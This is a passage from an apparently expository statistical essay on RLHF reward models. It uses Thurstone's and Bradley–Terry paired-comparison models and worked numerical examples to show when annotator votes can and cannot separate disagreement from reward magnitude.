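# When paired comparisons can separate annotator disagreement from reward magnitude

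## Why can the same vote split mean two different things?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model to what people want. A developer has the language model write two responses to a prompt and asks a person, the annotator, which is better. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns a single number, the reward, to any prompt and response. The developer then trains the language model further to make responses with high rewards more probable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that the practical reason for collecting choices is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

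A choice shows which response an annotator prefers but not by how much, and annotators often split. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, calculated the average size of the majority in public datasets where several people judged each pair of responses. It was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, two collections of human judgments about language-model answers. A 60–40 vote on a single pair could mean that every annotator regards one response as slightly better, and that small lapses of attention or mood account for the 40%. It could also mean that the annotators want different things. For example, one prompt in MultiPref asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and one response is 356 words long while the other is 53. Readers who like thoroughness will disagree with readers who like brevity, even if both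 groups read carefully.

This second kind of disagreement is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, the source of the necklace example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, after leaving out pairs on which annotators expressed only ties or slight preferences. They read samples of these cases and judged that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt had influenced over 75% of the disagreements.

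Whether the votes alone can show which situation holds is a statistical question that predates language models. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone raised it about handwriting specimens in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927).

### How votes become a reward

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most common type of reward model. If response A has reward r_A and response B has reward r_B, the Bradley–Terry formula is

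P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward does not change the probabilities.

To train the reward model, a developer typically takes a pretrained language model and replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single number. The reward model scores both responses in a pair, and the training program computes the loss −ln σ(chosen reward − rejected reward). The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all recorded choices.

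Suppose a share p of annotators chooses B over A, and let d be B's reward minus A's. Votes for B push the fitted d up, and votes for A push it down. The average loss on this pair is −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)), which is lowest where σ(d) = p, so the best-fitting d is ln(p / (1 − p)). A 60% share gives a d of 0.41, and a 90% share gives 2.20. Under this formula, the vote share measures the gap between the two rewards, so a nearly even vote can only mean that the rewards are close.

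This assumes the developer keeps the individual votes or the vote share. Halpern and colleagues point out that typical alignment datasets collapse several votes into one majority label. Training then treats a 60–40 pair as if everyone had agreed, and no analysis of the dataset can recover the split.

### Latent value, margin and dispersion

Thurstone's account begins one step earlier, with how an annotator perceives a response. The latent value of a response is the unobserved worth that an annotator sees in it when judging it. This value varies between annotators, and between occasions for the same annotator. A response therefore has both an average latent value and a dispersion, which is the standard deviation of its latent value across annotators and occasions. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, also from 1927, calls this the "discriminal dispersion". It is large for an ambiguous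 specimen, in which people perceive widely different degrees of excellence.

The margin between two responses, A and B, is the difference between their average latent values. This is the reward magnitude, which a developer would like a reward model to learn. The pair dispersion is the standard deviation of the difference between the two latent values. If the values vary independently, the pair dispersion equals √((dispersion of A)² + (dispersion of B)²). Thurstone's general law adds a correlation term, because a judge in a generous mood may see more merit in both responses at once. Simpler versions set the correlation to zero.

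On each occasion the annotator chooses the response with the higher latent value. A therefore beats B whenever A's latent value minus B's comes out positive. If latent values follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, this difference is also normal, with the margin as its average and the pair dispersion as its standard deviation. The probability that it is positive is

P(A beats B) = Φ(margin / pair dispersion).

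Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Φ(0) is 0.50, Φ(0.36) is about 0.64 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) illustrates the formula with data from 303 students in Vienna who said where they would rather spend a semester abroad. In units of the pair dispersion, London's estimated worth is 0.982 and Paris's is 0.561, so the model's probability that a student prefers London to Paris is Φ(0.421), or 66%. In the raw data, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference.

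Two cases of Thurstone's law matter most here. In Case V, the equal-variance model, latent values are independent and normal, and all responses share the same dispersion. In Case III, the unequal-variance model, each response has its own dispersion. The Bradley–Terry formula is closely related to the equal-variance model. Cattelan treats the two as members of one family that differ only in the curve, normal or logistic, that converts a difference in worth into a probability. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) write the Bradley–Terry latent value as the reward plus random noise from a fixed distribution, so the noise has the same spread for a bland answer as for a polarizing one.

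### Two responses with the same share of the vote

Suppose one prompt has three responses, A, B and C. Annotators largely agree on how good A is and on how good B is. C is a contested response, meaning its latent value has a large dispersion because annotators disagree about it.

| Response | Average | Dispersion | Margin over A | Pair dispersion with A | Ratio | Share of votes against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
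| A | 0 | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| B | 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 | √(1 + 1) = 1.41 | 0.36 | 64% |
| C | 1.13 | 3 | 1.13 | √(1 + 9) = 3.16 | 0.36 | 64% |

B and C win the same share of votes against A, although C's average margin over A is more than twice B's. C's higher average raises its share, but its wider dispersion brings the share back towards 50%. The two responses would serve users very differently. About 15% of judgments of C fall more than two units below A's average, compared with fewer than 1% of judgments of B. About 27% of judgments put C above 3, while fewer than 1% put B that high.

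A design identifies a quantity if unlimited data from that design would determine it uniquely. Comparisons with A identify the ratio of margin to pair dispersion, which is 0.36 for both B and C, but not the margin or the pair dispersion separately. A million more votes would make the 64% estimate more precise but would not help distinguish the two explanations. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every average and every dispersion changes no probability, and a normalization, such as setting A's average to 0 and its dispersion to 1, removes it by convention. But even after this normalization, a 64% share for C is compatible with a margin of 0.51 and a dispersion of 1, a margin of 1.13 and a dispersion of 3, and infinitely many other combinations.

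A direct vote between B and C would give evidence that the dispersions differ. C's margin over B is 0.62 and their pair dispersion is 3.16, so C would win about 58% of the time. If the dispersions were equal, B and C should split evenly, because they do equally well against A. Even with this vote, three responses supply too few vote shares to determine all the averages and dispersions.

### Thurstone's handwriting specimens

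In the 1920s, educational psychologists built quality scales for handwriting and children's drawings on the principle that differences noticed equally often are equal. If judges prefer specimen B to A as often as they prefer C to B, the scale makes the step from A to B equal to the step from B to C. Thurstone constructed a case in which this principle fails, though he wrote that it sounds so obvious that it is tempting to take it for an axiom.

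Several hundred judges compare three specimens. They agree most closely about A, less about B and least about C, with dispersions of 1, 1.5 and 2.25. B's average is 1 above A's, and C's average is 1.5 above B's. The formula gives Φ(1 / 1.80) for B against A and Φ(1.5 / 2.70) for C against B, and both come to 71%. The vote splits are the same even though the step from B to C is 1.5 times the step from A to B, because the dispersions are also 1.5 times as large.

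Thurstone also described the converse case, in which B and C have the same average, well above A's, but A and B are easy to judge and C is hard. Judges might prefer B to A 90 or 95% of the time but C to A only 70 or 80% of the time. Dispersions of 1 for A and B and 2.8 for C, with a margin of 2 over A, give 92% and 75%. An investigator who looked only at the comparisons with A would rank B well above C, even though judges comparing B with C would split evenly.

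Equal vote shares therefore show equal differences only when the dispersions are equal. Thurstone thought equal dispersions were probably a safe assumption for lifted weights, since the cylinders all look alike and careful experimenters even keep them at the same temperature. He thought the assumption was unlikely to hold for English compositions and wanted it checked experimentally in each case. The same doubt applies to language model answers, which are much more like compositions than weights.

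### Disagreement as a smaller margin

A Bradley–Terry reward model has no separate parameter for dispersion. Fang and colleagues observe that even when training uses the full vote shares, the model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between rewards. For example, if C's average stays at 1.13 but its dispersion grows, the fitted reward gap shrinks.

| Dispersion of C | True margin over A | Share of votes against A | Bradley–Terry lead over A |
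|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 79% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 64% | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.13 | 57% | 0.3 |

The average worth of C does not change between the rows, but its fitted lead falls by more than three quarters because annotators differ more about it. Bradley–Terry rewards and Thurstone's latent values have different units, so the numbers are comparable down the last column but not across a row. At a dispersion of 3, C's lead is the same as B's, so further training the language model on these rewards would treat B and C as equally good.

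Votes between B and C only partly fix this. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all three pairs predicts shares of roughly 62% for B over A, 66% for C over A and 55% for C over B, while the true shares are 64%, 64% and 58%. The fitted margin of C over A is then about one and a half times that of B over A, while the true ratio is 2.2. The predicted shares are off by only 2 or 3 points, which a developer would have trouble noticing with a handful of annotators per pair.

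The shrinkage is defensible if the aim is to predict how a vote between two responses will go, since the lead of 0.6 is right for that purpose. A developer might also be content for divisive answers to earn less. But nobody chose the size of that penalty, which is a by-product of the formula, and the same number also represents a mild and general improvement. Halpern and colleagues describe Bradley–Terry training as treating annotators as "interchangeable sensors of a single value system". Liu and colleagues likewise note that the formula implicitly gives all annotators one shared preference mechanism.

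### Persistent disagreement and momentary inconsistency

A large dispersion can have two sources. One is persistent disagreement, meaning differences between annotators that remain when each answers again. The other is momentary inconsistency, meaning variation in one annotator's answers to the same question. Thurstone's law covers both with a single number. In Case I of *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, one observer judges the same pair many times, and the dispersion describes that observer's fluctuations. Case II extends the formula to a group in which each judge sees each pair once, so the dispersion also includes differences between people. Thurstone was less certain of this extension. He wrote that a normal distribution was a safe assumption provided that the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of the specimen.

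C's dispersion of 3 is a variance of 9. Because variances add, 8 of that could come from lasting differences in taste between annotators and 1 from momentary fluctuation. All 9 could equally come from fluctuation, in which case every annotator has the same average opinion of C but applies it inconsistently, so C is hard to judge but not contested. The share against A is 64% in both cases. In anonymous comparisons, which are forced choices with no record of who made them, each vote is a single draw from the combined variation, so comparing C with more responses could at best reveal the total of 9. Separating the two sources requires other data, such as the same annotator's answers to the same question asked twice.

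Momentary inconsistency is large enough to matter. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases, with 73.9% agreement where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and because the scale had a middle option, some changes may not have been reversals. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes annotators who scored identical content more than once. One gave the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" an 87 and a 54. Another gave a response that only repeated the prompt a 47 and then a 1, which suggests they failed to read it the first time.

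The best response to a split vote depends on which of these caused it. If everyone finds B slightly better, the 36% who chose A are mostly noise. Clearer instructions or more votes per pair will reduce that noise, and shifting the language model towards B does little harm to anyone. If C is contested, more votes will only confirm the split. Serving C to everyone would please some users a great deal and annoy others, so the developer would do better to learn which users want responses like C and personalize. If annotators had no real preference but the form made them choose, it makes sense to ask again in a way that lets them say so.

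In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) describe three populations of annotators that all produce a 50–50 split in anonymous votes on a single pair of responses, A and B. In the first, all annotators are alike and each answers at random. In the second, half would always choose A and half would always choose B. In the third, everyone regards the responses as tied or incomparable, so the forced choice becomes a coin toss. They prove that if two populations yield the same votes, any test that uses only those votes to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, however many annotators vote.

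## Which normalizations does the model need, and what do they hide?

Different sets of averages and dispersions can predict the same votes, and no test of the votes can then tell them apart. Some of these sets differ only in scale and zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, so a normalization that picks one of them is harmless. Other sets describe different populations, such as annotators who disagree about C and annotators who disagree about A and B. A normalization that picks one of those assumes, without evidence, what the annotators disagree about.

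### The free origin and the free unit

With μ for a response's average and σ for its dispersion, the formula for independent latent values is

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)).

Adding a constant b to every average leaves the numerator unchanged, because (μ_A + b) − (μ_B + b) = μ_A − μ_B. Multiplying every average and every dispersion by a positive number c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c, which cancels. No number of votes can therefore determine b or c. *Analysis of Paired Comparison Data Using Monte Carlo EM Algorithms* (Tsai, 2001) attributes this ambiguity to the difference structure and discrete nature of paired comparisons. The origin is free because the comparisons depend only on differences, and the unit is free because a choice does not show the size of the difference.

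Cattelan points out that, because the scale has no origin, two people can make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. A reward of 0 therefore doesn't indicate a mediocre response. With A's average set to 0, the averages of B and C are 0.51 and 1.13. Another common convention makes the averages sum to zero, which gives −0.55, −0.04 and 0.58 for A, B and C. C's average is about twice B's under the first convention and has the opposite sign under the second, so the ratio of two averages is meaningless. Ratios of margins can still be interpreted, since C's lead over A is 2.2 times B's lead over A under both conventions.

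Fang and colleagues prove both facts in their Proposition 1, for reward models that output an average and a dispersion for each response. Predicted vote shares stay the same under "reward translation", which adds one constant to every average, and under "joint positive scaling", which multiplies all averages and dispersions by one positive number. They add that a Bradley–Terry model allows only reward translation. However, its unit comes from its assumption of equal noise, not from the votes.

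### A separate unit for every prompt

The proposition uses one constant and one multiplier for the whole model, but the ambiguity is larger. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, so the formula never combines values from different prompts. The constant and multiplier can therefore differ for every prompt without changing any predicted vote. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, make the same point about a logistic model in which each prompt has its own noise scale. Multiplying a prompt's rewards and noise scale by the same factor leaves all choice probabilities unchanged.

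Suppose a second prompt has responses D, E and F, whose vote shares match those of A, B and C. Averages of 0, 0.51 and 1.13 with dispersions of 1, 1 and 3 fit these votes, and so do averages of 0, 0.10 and 0.23 with dispersions of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. F is as contested as C under the first set of values, but under the second it is less contested than A, about which annotators largely agree. Cattelan describes the same problem for two studies of beverages, whose paired comparisons a researcher can combine only if at least one drink appears in both. Two prompts normally have no response in common, so their comparisons can't be combined this way.

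The ambiguity also brings back the problem of the split vote, now for whole prompts. Suppose a political question doubles the dispersion of every response and leaves the averages alone, so that they are 0, 0.51 and 1.13 with dispersions of 2, 2 and 6. B's share against A falls from 64% to 57%. Averages of 0, 0.26 and 0.57 with dispersions of 1, 1 and 3 predict the same votes on all three pairs. Votes therefore can't distinguish a prompt that makes annotators disagree more about every response from one whose responses are closer together, and adding more responses to the prompt does not help.

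The free constant does no harm in training because it cancels whenever the developer compares two responses to one prompt, but the multiplier matters more. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) sets out the usual objective, in which the developer maximizes reward minus a penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from a reference version of the language model. The best solution multiplies the reference model's odds of producing C instead of A by e^(margin / λ). With λ = 1, a margin of 1.13 multiplies these odds by 3.1, and a margin of 0.57 multiplies them by 1.8. The unit on each prompt therefore determines how far training moves the model from the reference version on that prompt.

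Some assumption has to relate the noise on different prompts. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes it is equal on all of them. Khorasani and colleagues instead train a small network to predict a noise scale from features of the prompt. They keep its output between 1/2 and 2, so no prompt can be modeled as more than four times as noisy as another. They also set the geometric mean of the scales over the training prompts to 1 and penalize departures from 1. They note that a single pair of responses cannot identify a prompt's scale, and most of their training prompts have only one distinct pair, so votes alone could not determine these scales. The network learns from annotators' ratings of how strong each preference was, together with rewards from auxiliary models.

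The resulting language model beat one trained by the standard method in 68% of comparisons on 400 test prompts, with a reward model as judge. This version also used preference strength and corrected for response length, so the result does not show that the scale measures disagreement. Khorasani and colleagues warn that the scale may reflect annotator uncertainty, task difficulty, an unclear prompt or errors in the auxiliary models.

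### Three ways to fix the unit

Within one prompt, a researcher has to choose a unit before reporting any numbers, for example by setting either one response's dispersion or the average dispersion to 1. The table applies these conventions to A, B and C, with A's average set to 0 throughout.

| Convention | Averages of A, B, C | Dispersions of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A's dispersion is 1 | 0, 0.51, 1.13 | 1, 1, 3 |
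| C's dispersion is 1 | 0, 0.17, 0.38 | 0.33, 0.33, 1 |
| Average dispersion is 1 | 0, 0.31, 0.68 | 0.6, 0.6, 1.8 |

In every row, C's dispersion is three times A's, C's margin over A is 2.2 times B's, and each margin is 0.36 times its pair dispersion. But the numbers themselves change by a factor of up to three between rows. A developer who withholds any response with a dispersion above 2 would therefore withhold C under the first convention and serve it under the other two.

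Each convention also has its own weakness. If a single response is the reference, any error in estimating its dispersion affects the numbers for all the others. If the reference is a bland answer on one prompt and a polarizing one on the next, the other responses look contested on the first prompt and uncontroversial on the second. Setting the average dispersion to 1 avoids relying on one response, but the numbers then depend on which responses are included. If the researcher drops C, the dispersions of A and B rise from 0.6 to 1 even though the annotators' opinions haven't changed. Applying this convention to each prompt separately also gives a political question and an arithmetic problem the same average dispersion.

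The third option is to fix the noise. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) notes that the merit parameters have no scale of their own and sets Thurstone's σ to 1. In the equal-variance model, the noise is the only source of spread, so fixing it fixes the unit. Readers still need to know which noise is set to 1, because a 64% share corresponds to a margin of 0.36 if the pair dispersion is 1, 0.51 if each response's dispersion is 1, and 0.58 in Bradley–Terry units.

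A fixed noise term no longer fixes the unit once each response also has its own dispersion. Suppose every comparison adds a noise term with variance 1, so that the pair variance is σ_A² + σ_B² + 1. Multiply all averages by c and replace each σ² with c²σ² + (c² − 1)/2. The new pair variance is

c²(σ_A² + σ_B²) + (c² − 1) + 1 = c²(σ_A² + σ_B² + 1).

Numerator and denominator again grow by the same factor, so the votes stay the same. For A, B and C, dispersions of 0.71, 0.71 and 2.92 fit the votes. So do 1.87, 1.87 and 5.96 with averages twice as large, and 0, 0 and 2 with averages 0.71 times as large. C's dispersion is 4.1 times A's in the first set and 3.2 times A's in the second, while A's dispersion is zero in the third. Anonymous comparisons cannot separate the noise from the dispersions, so this convention does not preserve even the ratio of two dispersions.

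### When latent values are correlated

The analysis so far assumes that latent values are independent, but Thurstone's general law allows them to be correlated. Let Σ be their covariance matrix, with each response's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of responses elsewhere. The variance of the difference between A and B is Σ_AA + Σ_BB − 2Σ_AB, and its square root is the pair dispersion.

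Adding the same random amount M to the latent value of every response on each occasion leaves every difference, and so every choice, unchanged. M could be a general mood, but it could also be correlated with the values of particular responses. The covariance between responses i and j changes by d_i + d_j, where d_i is the covariance of M with response i plus half the variance of M. In matrix notation, Σ becomes Σ + d1′ + 1d′, where d is the column of these numbers and 1 is a column of ones. For responses A and B, the variances change by 2d_A and 2d_B and the covariance changes by d_A + d_B, so the variance of their difference changes by 2d_A + 2d_B − 2(d_A + d_B) = 0.

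Cattelan gives an example with three items where every judge compares every pair. One model has independent latent values, each with variance 1. The other uses d = (−1/8, 1/4, 1/8).

| | Independent model | Shifted model |
|---|---|---|
| Variances of items 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.75, 1.5, 1.25 |
| Covariance of items 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Covariance of items 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance of items 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.375 |
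| Variance of each pairwise difference | 2 | 2 |

For items 2 and 3, the shifted model gives 1.5 + 1.25 − 2 × 0.375 = 2. An analyst who fitted this model might report that annotators disagree about item 2 twice as much as about item 1, measured by variance, while one who fitted the independent model would report no difference. Collecting more judgments of this kind could not show which model is correct.

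The same shift can move the disagreement from C to A and B. Each row of the next table predicts the same votes. In every row, the averages for A, B and C are 0, 0.51 and 1.13, and the pair dispersions are 1.41 for A and B and 3.16 for A and C and for B and C. The last column shows which response a cautious developer would serve if they chose the one with the highest average minus dispersion.

| d for A, B, C | Dispersions of A, B, C | Correlation of A and B | Cautious choice |
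|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 3 | 0 | B |
| 2, 2, −2 | 2.24, 2.24, 2.24 | 0.80 | C |
| 4, 4, −4 | 3, 3, 1 | 0.89 | C |

Suppose answers A and B are short and C is long. In the first row, annotators disagree only about the long answer. In the last row, they disagree only about the short ones, so those who like A tend to like B as well. The cautious rule picks B in the first row and C in the other two.

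Assuming independence removes this ambiguity. If the pair variances V are known and all correlations are zero, A's variance must be (V_AB + V_AC − V_BC)/2 = (2 + 10 − 10)/2 = 1, and C's must be (10 + 10 − 2)/2 = 9. The Gaussian reward model that Fang and colleagues study makes this assumption, since its formula has no correlation term. The assumption is doubtful when two responses share a style that some annotators like and others dislike. If the last row of the table is correct, a model that assumes independence will produce the estimates in the first row, and C will appear contested because it differs from A and B.

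A good fit does not justify the assumption either. In *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005) analyzed how 57 Spanish psychology students ranked four career areas. The equal-variance model fitted well, and the more general models did not fit significantly better. They then doubled the covariance matrix and shifted it. This changed the four variances from 1 each to 1.6, 3, 1.6 and 3.2 and made all the preferences correlated, but the fit stayed exactly the same. They concluded that the data were consistent with uncorrelated preferences but could not establish that the preferences were uncorrelated.

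Without an independence assumption, comparisons can at best show which pairs are contested, not which response in a pair causes the disagreement. Anonymous votes may not even show which pairs are contested. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that when correlations are unrestricted, infinitely many combinations of averages and covariances give the same pairwise probabilities, even after normalization.

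### Equivalence classes

Tsai (2000) described these ambiguities in general terms in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, using equivalence classes. Each class contains all the parameter sets that predict the same probabilities, and Tsai worked out the classes for Thurstone's Case III and Case V. Cheng, Yang and Hsu (2025) explain in *Identifiability of Polychoric Models with Latent Elliptical Distributions* that every parameter set belongs to exactly one class. Unlimited data would determine the class, and the modeler then chooses a member of it by convention.

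This gives a test for any proposed convention. If exactly one member of every class satisfies it, the convention is a pure normalization and excludes no pattern of votes. If several members of a class satisfy it, the parameters are still ambiguous. If no member of some class satisfies it, the convention excludes patterns of votes that could occur, so it is an assumption that data could contradict.

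For the unequal-variance model, Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt set one average to 0 and one variance to 1, matching the choice made for A above. If latent values are independent, also giving all responses the same dispersion rules out some voting patterns, including the votes on A, B and C. If correlations are free, equal dispersions can be a mere convention. *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons* (Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández, 2007) shows that a researcher can then set every variance to 1 with no loss of fit, as in the middle row of the table for A, B and C. A reader therefore can't infer anything about which responses are contested from equal dispersions in such an analysis.

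Conclusions about correlations also depend on the convention. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández analyzed the choices of 96 female students who said which of six celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. Under one convention, the correlation between preferences for Nancy Reagan and Hillary Clinton was −0.37. They expected a stronger negative relation, so they switched to another solution in the class, which fit identically and gave −0.51. In the first solution, preference for the speed skater Bonnie Blair had a statistically significant positive correlation with preference for each of the other celebrities except Clinton, but in the second none of those correlations was significant.

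Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández also show that a convention can have the right number of constraints and still fail the test. When every judge compares every pair, the model for n responses needs n + 2 constraints. Setting all n variances to 1, one average to 0 and the noise variance to 1 gives the required number. But if the true correlations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 and the true noise variance is 0.1, these constraints would require correlations of −3, −5 and −6, which are impossible.

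### Normalizations that nobody chose

A researcher who writes "set A's dispersion to 1" states the convention openly, but in machine learning it is often built into a formula or a training setting. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on annotators' choices without a separate reward model, has a coefficient β that developers usually treat as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Kruzhilov shows that β equals λ/s, where λ is the penalty strength in units of reward and s is the scale of the annotators' noise. Setting s = 1 hides the noise scale. A β of 0.1 could mean a penalty of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1 or a penalty of 0.2 with a noise scale of 2, and the training loss is the same either way.

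Priors and regularization can fix a unit in the same way. Suppose a statistician adds a penalty on the squared logarithm of each dispersion, which expresses a mild belief that dispersions are near 1. Multiplying all averages and dispersions by c changes the penalty but not the vote probabilities, so even a weak penalty decides the unit. The penalty is smallest when the logarithms average zero, which sets the geometric mean of the dispersions to 1. For A, B and C, dispersions of 1, 1 and 3 would become 0.69, 0.69 and 2.08. If the same penalty applies to every prompt and the model is flexible enough, each prompt gets a geometric mean of 1, and a prompt on which all responses are contested looks no different from the rest.

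The network's architecture can also affect the final unit, because training on comparisons alone doesn't determine the overall scale of the averages and dispersions on a prompt. The unit can then depend on the starting values, the penalty on large weights and the features that prompts share inside the network. For example, Fang and colleagues compute each variance by passing one network output through the softplus function, ln(1 + e^z), which keeps the variance positive. If that output starts near zero, every variance starts near 0.69 and every dispersion near 0.83. To keep the unit from depending on such details, they add judgments of single responses against two fixed thresholds.

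A developer who has only comparisons can at least check for the problem by training the model several times with different starting values and penalties. The predicted vote shares should be nearly the same each time. If responses to different prompts change order between runs when ranked by dispersion, the votes did not determine that ranking.

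## How many responses must be compared to estimate unequal variances?

Fixing the origin and the unit sets one average and one dispersion. An analyst can then compare the number of remaining unknowns with the number of vote shares, as Thurstone did in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, to find the smallest number of responses that could reveal unequal dispersions. Even with that many responses, the dispersions can't be determined for some sets, however many votes the annotators cast.

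### Thurstone's five cases

The general law lets every pair of responses have its own correlation. Thurstone pointed out that this makes the problem insoluble, because each new vote share adds a new unknown. His five cases gradually simplify the law. Cases I and II, for one observer and for a group, keep the full formula but assume the same correlation for all pairs. Case III, the unequal-variance model, sets that correlation to zero. Case IV also assumes that the dispersions differ only mildly, preferably by 10% to 50%. The pair dispersion is then close to 0.71 times the sum of the two dispersions, which makes the equations linear. Case V assumes that all the dispersions are equal.

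Thurstone expected Case IV to be the most useful, largely because it made the arithmetic easier. Computers have removed that reason, so the choice today is between Case III and Case V.

Each of the n responses has an average and a dispersion, and the normalization fixes two of these 2n numbers. If annotators compare every pair, they supply n(n − 1)/2 vote shares.

| Responses | Vote shares | Unknowns in Case III (2n − 2) | Unknowns with a common correlation (2n − 1) |
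|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 15 | 10 | 11 |

Case III therefore needs at least four responses, and an unknown common correlation raises the minimum to five. With four, the six shares are just enough to calculate the six unknowns, so none are left to check the model. In the third part of *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1951), the statistician Frederick Mosteller noted that a model with independent values and unequal dispersions can be tested only with five or more responses. He called the fully general case, in which correlations also vary, "hopeless".

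### A fourth response exposes C

With only three responses, A, B and C, the vote shares leave one degree of freedom in the averages and standard deviations. The averages are 0, 0.51 and 1.13, and the standard deviations are 1, 1 and 3. Averages of 0, 0.81 and 1.91 with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 5.24 predict the same three vote shares, as does a continuous range of other solutions.

Now add D, an answer that everyone considers poor, with an average of −3 and a dispersion of 1. A beats D 98% of the time.

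| Response | Share against A | Ratio of margin to pair dispersion | Share against D | Ratio of margin to pair dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 64% | 0.36 | 99% | 2.48 |
| C | 64% | 0.36 | 90% | 1.31 |

B and C do equally well against A, so if their dispersions were equal, they would also do equally well against D. But C loses to D about one time in ten, while B loses to D less than one time in a hundred. Some annotators dislike C enough to prefer D, a plainly bad answer.

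If the values of A and D are known, C's dispersion can be calculated from its comparisons with them. C's ratio is 0.95 higher in the comparison with D than in the comparison with A. A and D have the same dispersion and their averages are 3 apart, so the pair dispersion must be 3 / 0.95 = 3.16. Squaring this and subtracting the opponent's variance of 1 gives C a variance of 9 and a dispersion of 3. The same calculation for B gives a pair dispersion of 3 / 2.12 = 1.41 and a dispersion of 1 for B itself.

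In practice the analyst has to estimate A and D together. D adds two unknowns and three shares, and the extra share removes the remaining degree of freedom. For example, if B's dispersion were 2, no average and dispersion for D could reproduce both its 98% loss rate against A and its 99% loss rate against B. Only the original values satisfy all six equations.

Adding D makes the answer worse for an analyst who assumes equal dispersions. The usual method converts each share into its ratio, then averages each response's ratios over all opponents, counting the response itself as an opponent with a ratio of zero. With A set at 0, this puts B at 0.44, C at 0.16 and D at −2.59. C ranks below B, although C has the higher average and wins 58% of their direct votes. A Bradley–Terry fit to A, B and C alone had ranked C above B.

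The other three responses keep their correct relative spacing, with each margin at 86% of its true size. The second part of Mosteller's series, *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons* (1951), gives the general result that if one response has an unusual dispersion and the analyst assumes equal dispersions, only that response is misplaced. A contested response's score can therefore be distorted without any sign of it in the other scores.

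### Which comparisons carry the information

Comparing two responses with nearly equal averages reveals almost nothing about dispersion, because responses with the same average split the vote evenly whether or not annotators agree about them. Wider dispersion pulls the vote share towards 50%, so its effect is visible only when the share would otherwise be well away from 50%. But if the averages are too far apart, the worse response almost never wins, and a few hundred votes will contain too few of its wins to measure.

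When the margin is known, a share of about 94%, between these extremes, provides the most information per vote about the pair dispersion. A 1% increase in the pair dispersion changes the share, p, by about 0.01 × zφ(z), where z is the ratio of margin to pair dispersion and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. Dividing the square of this change by the variance of a single vote, p(1 − p), gives the information per vote.

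| Expected share for the better response | Information about pair dispersion, relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 58% | 4% |
| 64% | 13% |
| 90% | 92% |
| 94% | 100% |
| 99% | 64% |
| 99.9% | 18% |

Suppose 100 annotators compare C with A and another 100 compare C with B. If the analyst knows A and B exactly, C's pair dispersion depends on the difference between C's two ratios. That difference is 0.16 with a standard error of 0.18, so these votes are too few to establish that it is positive. If the second group compares C with D instead, the difference is 0.95 with a standard error of 0.22, which gives a range of roughly 2.4 to 4.0 for C's dispersion. If D's average were −10, C would beat it 99.98% of the time, and 100 votes would usually include none for D.

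Thurstone recognized that lopsided shares give less reliable ratios, and he worked out weights for them. For the same number of votes, a ratio from a 99% share has about three times the standard error of one from a 55% share. Comparisons with D are still valuable because the difference they measure is several times larger, which more than offsets the extra noise.

The reference response works equally well whether it is clearly better or clearly worse, since the formula treats both directions alike, but its own dispersion should be small. If annotators disagreed about D as much as about C, the pair dispersion would be 4.24 instead of 3.16, and C's contribution would be harder to isolate.

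### When enough equations are still not enough

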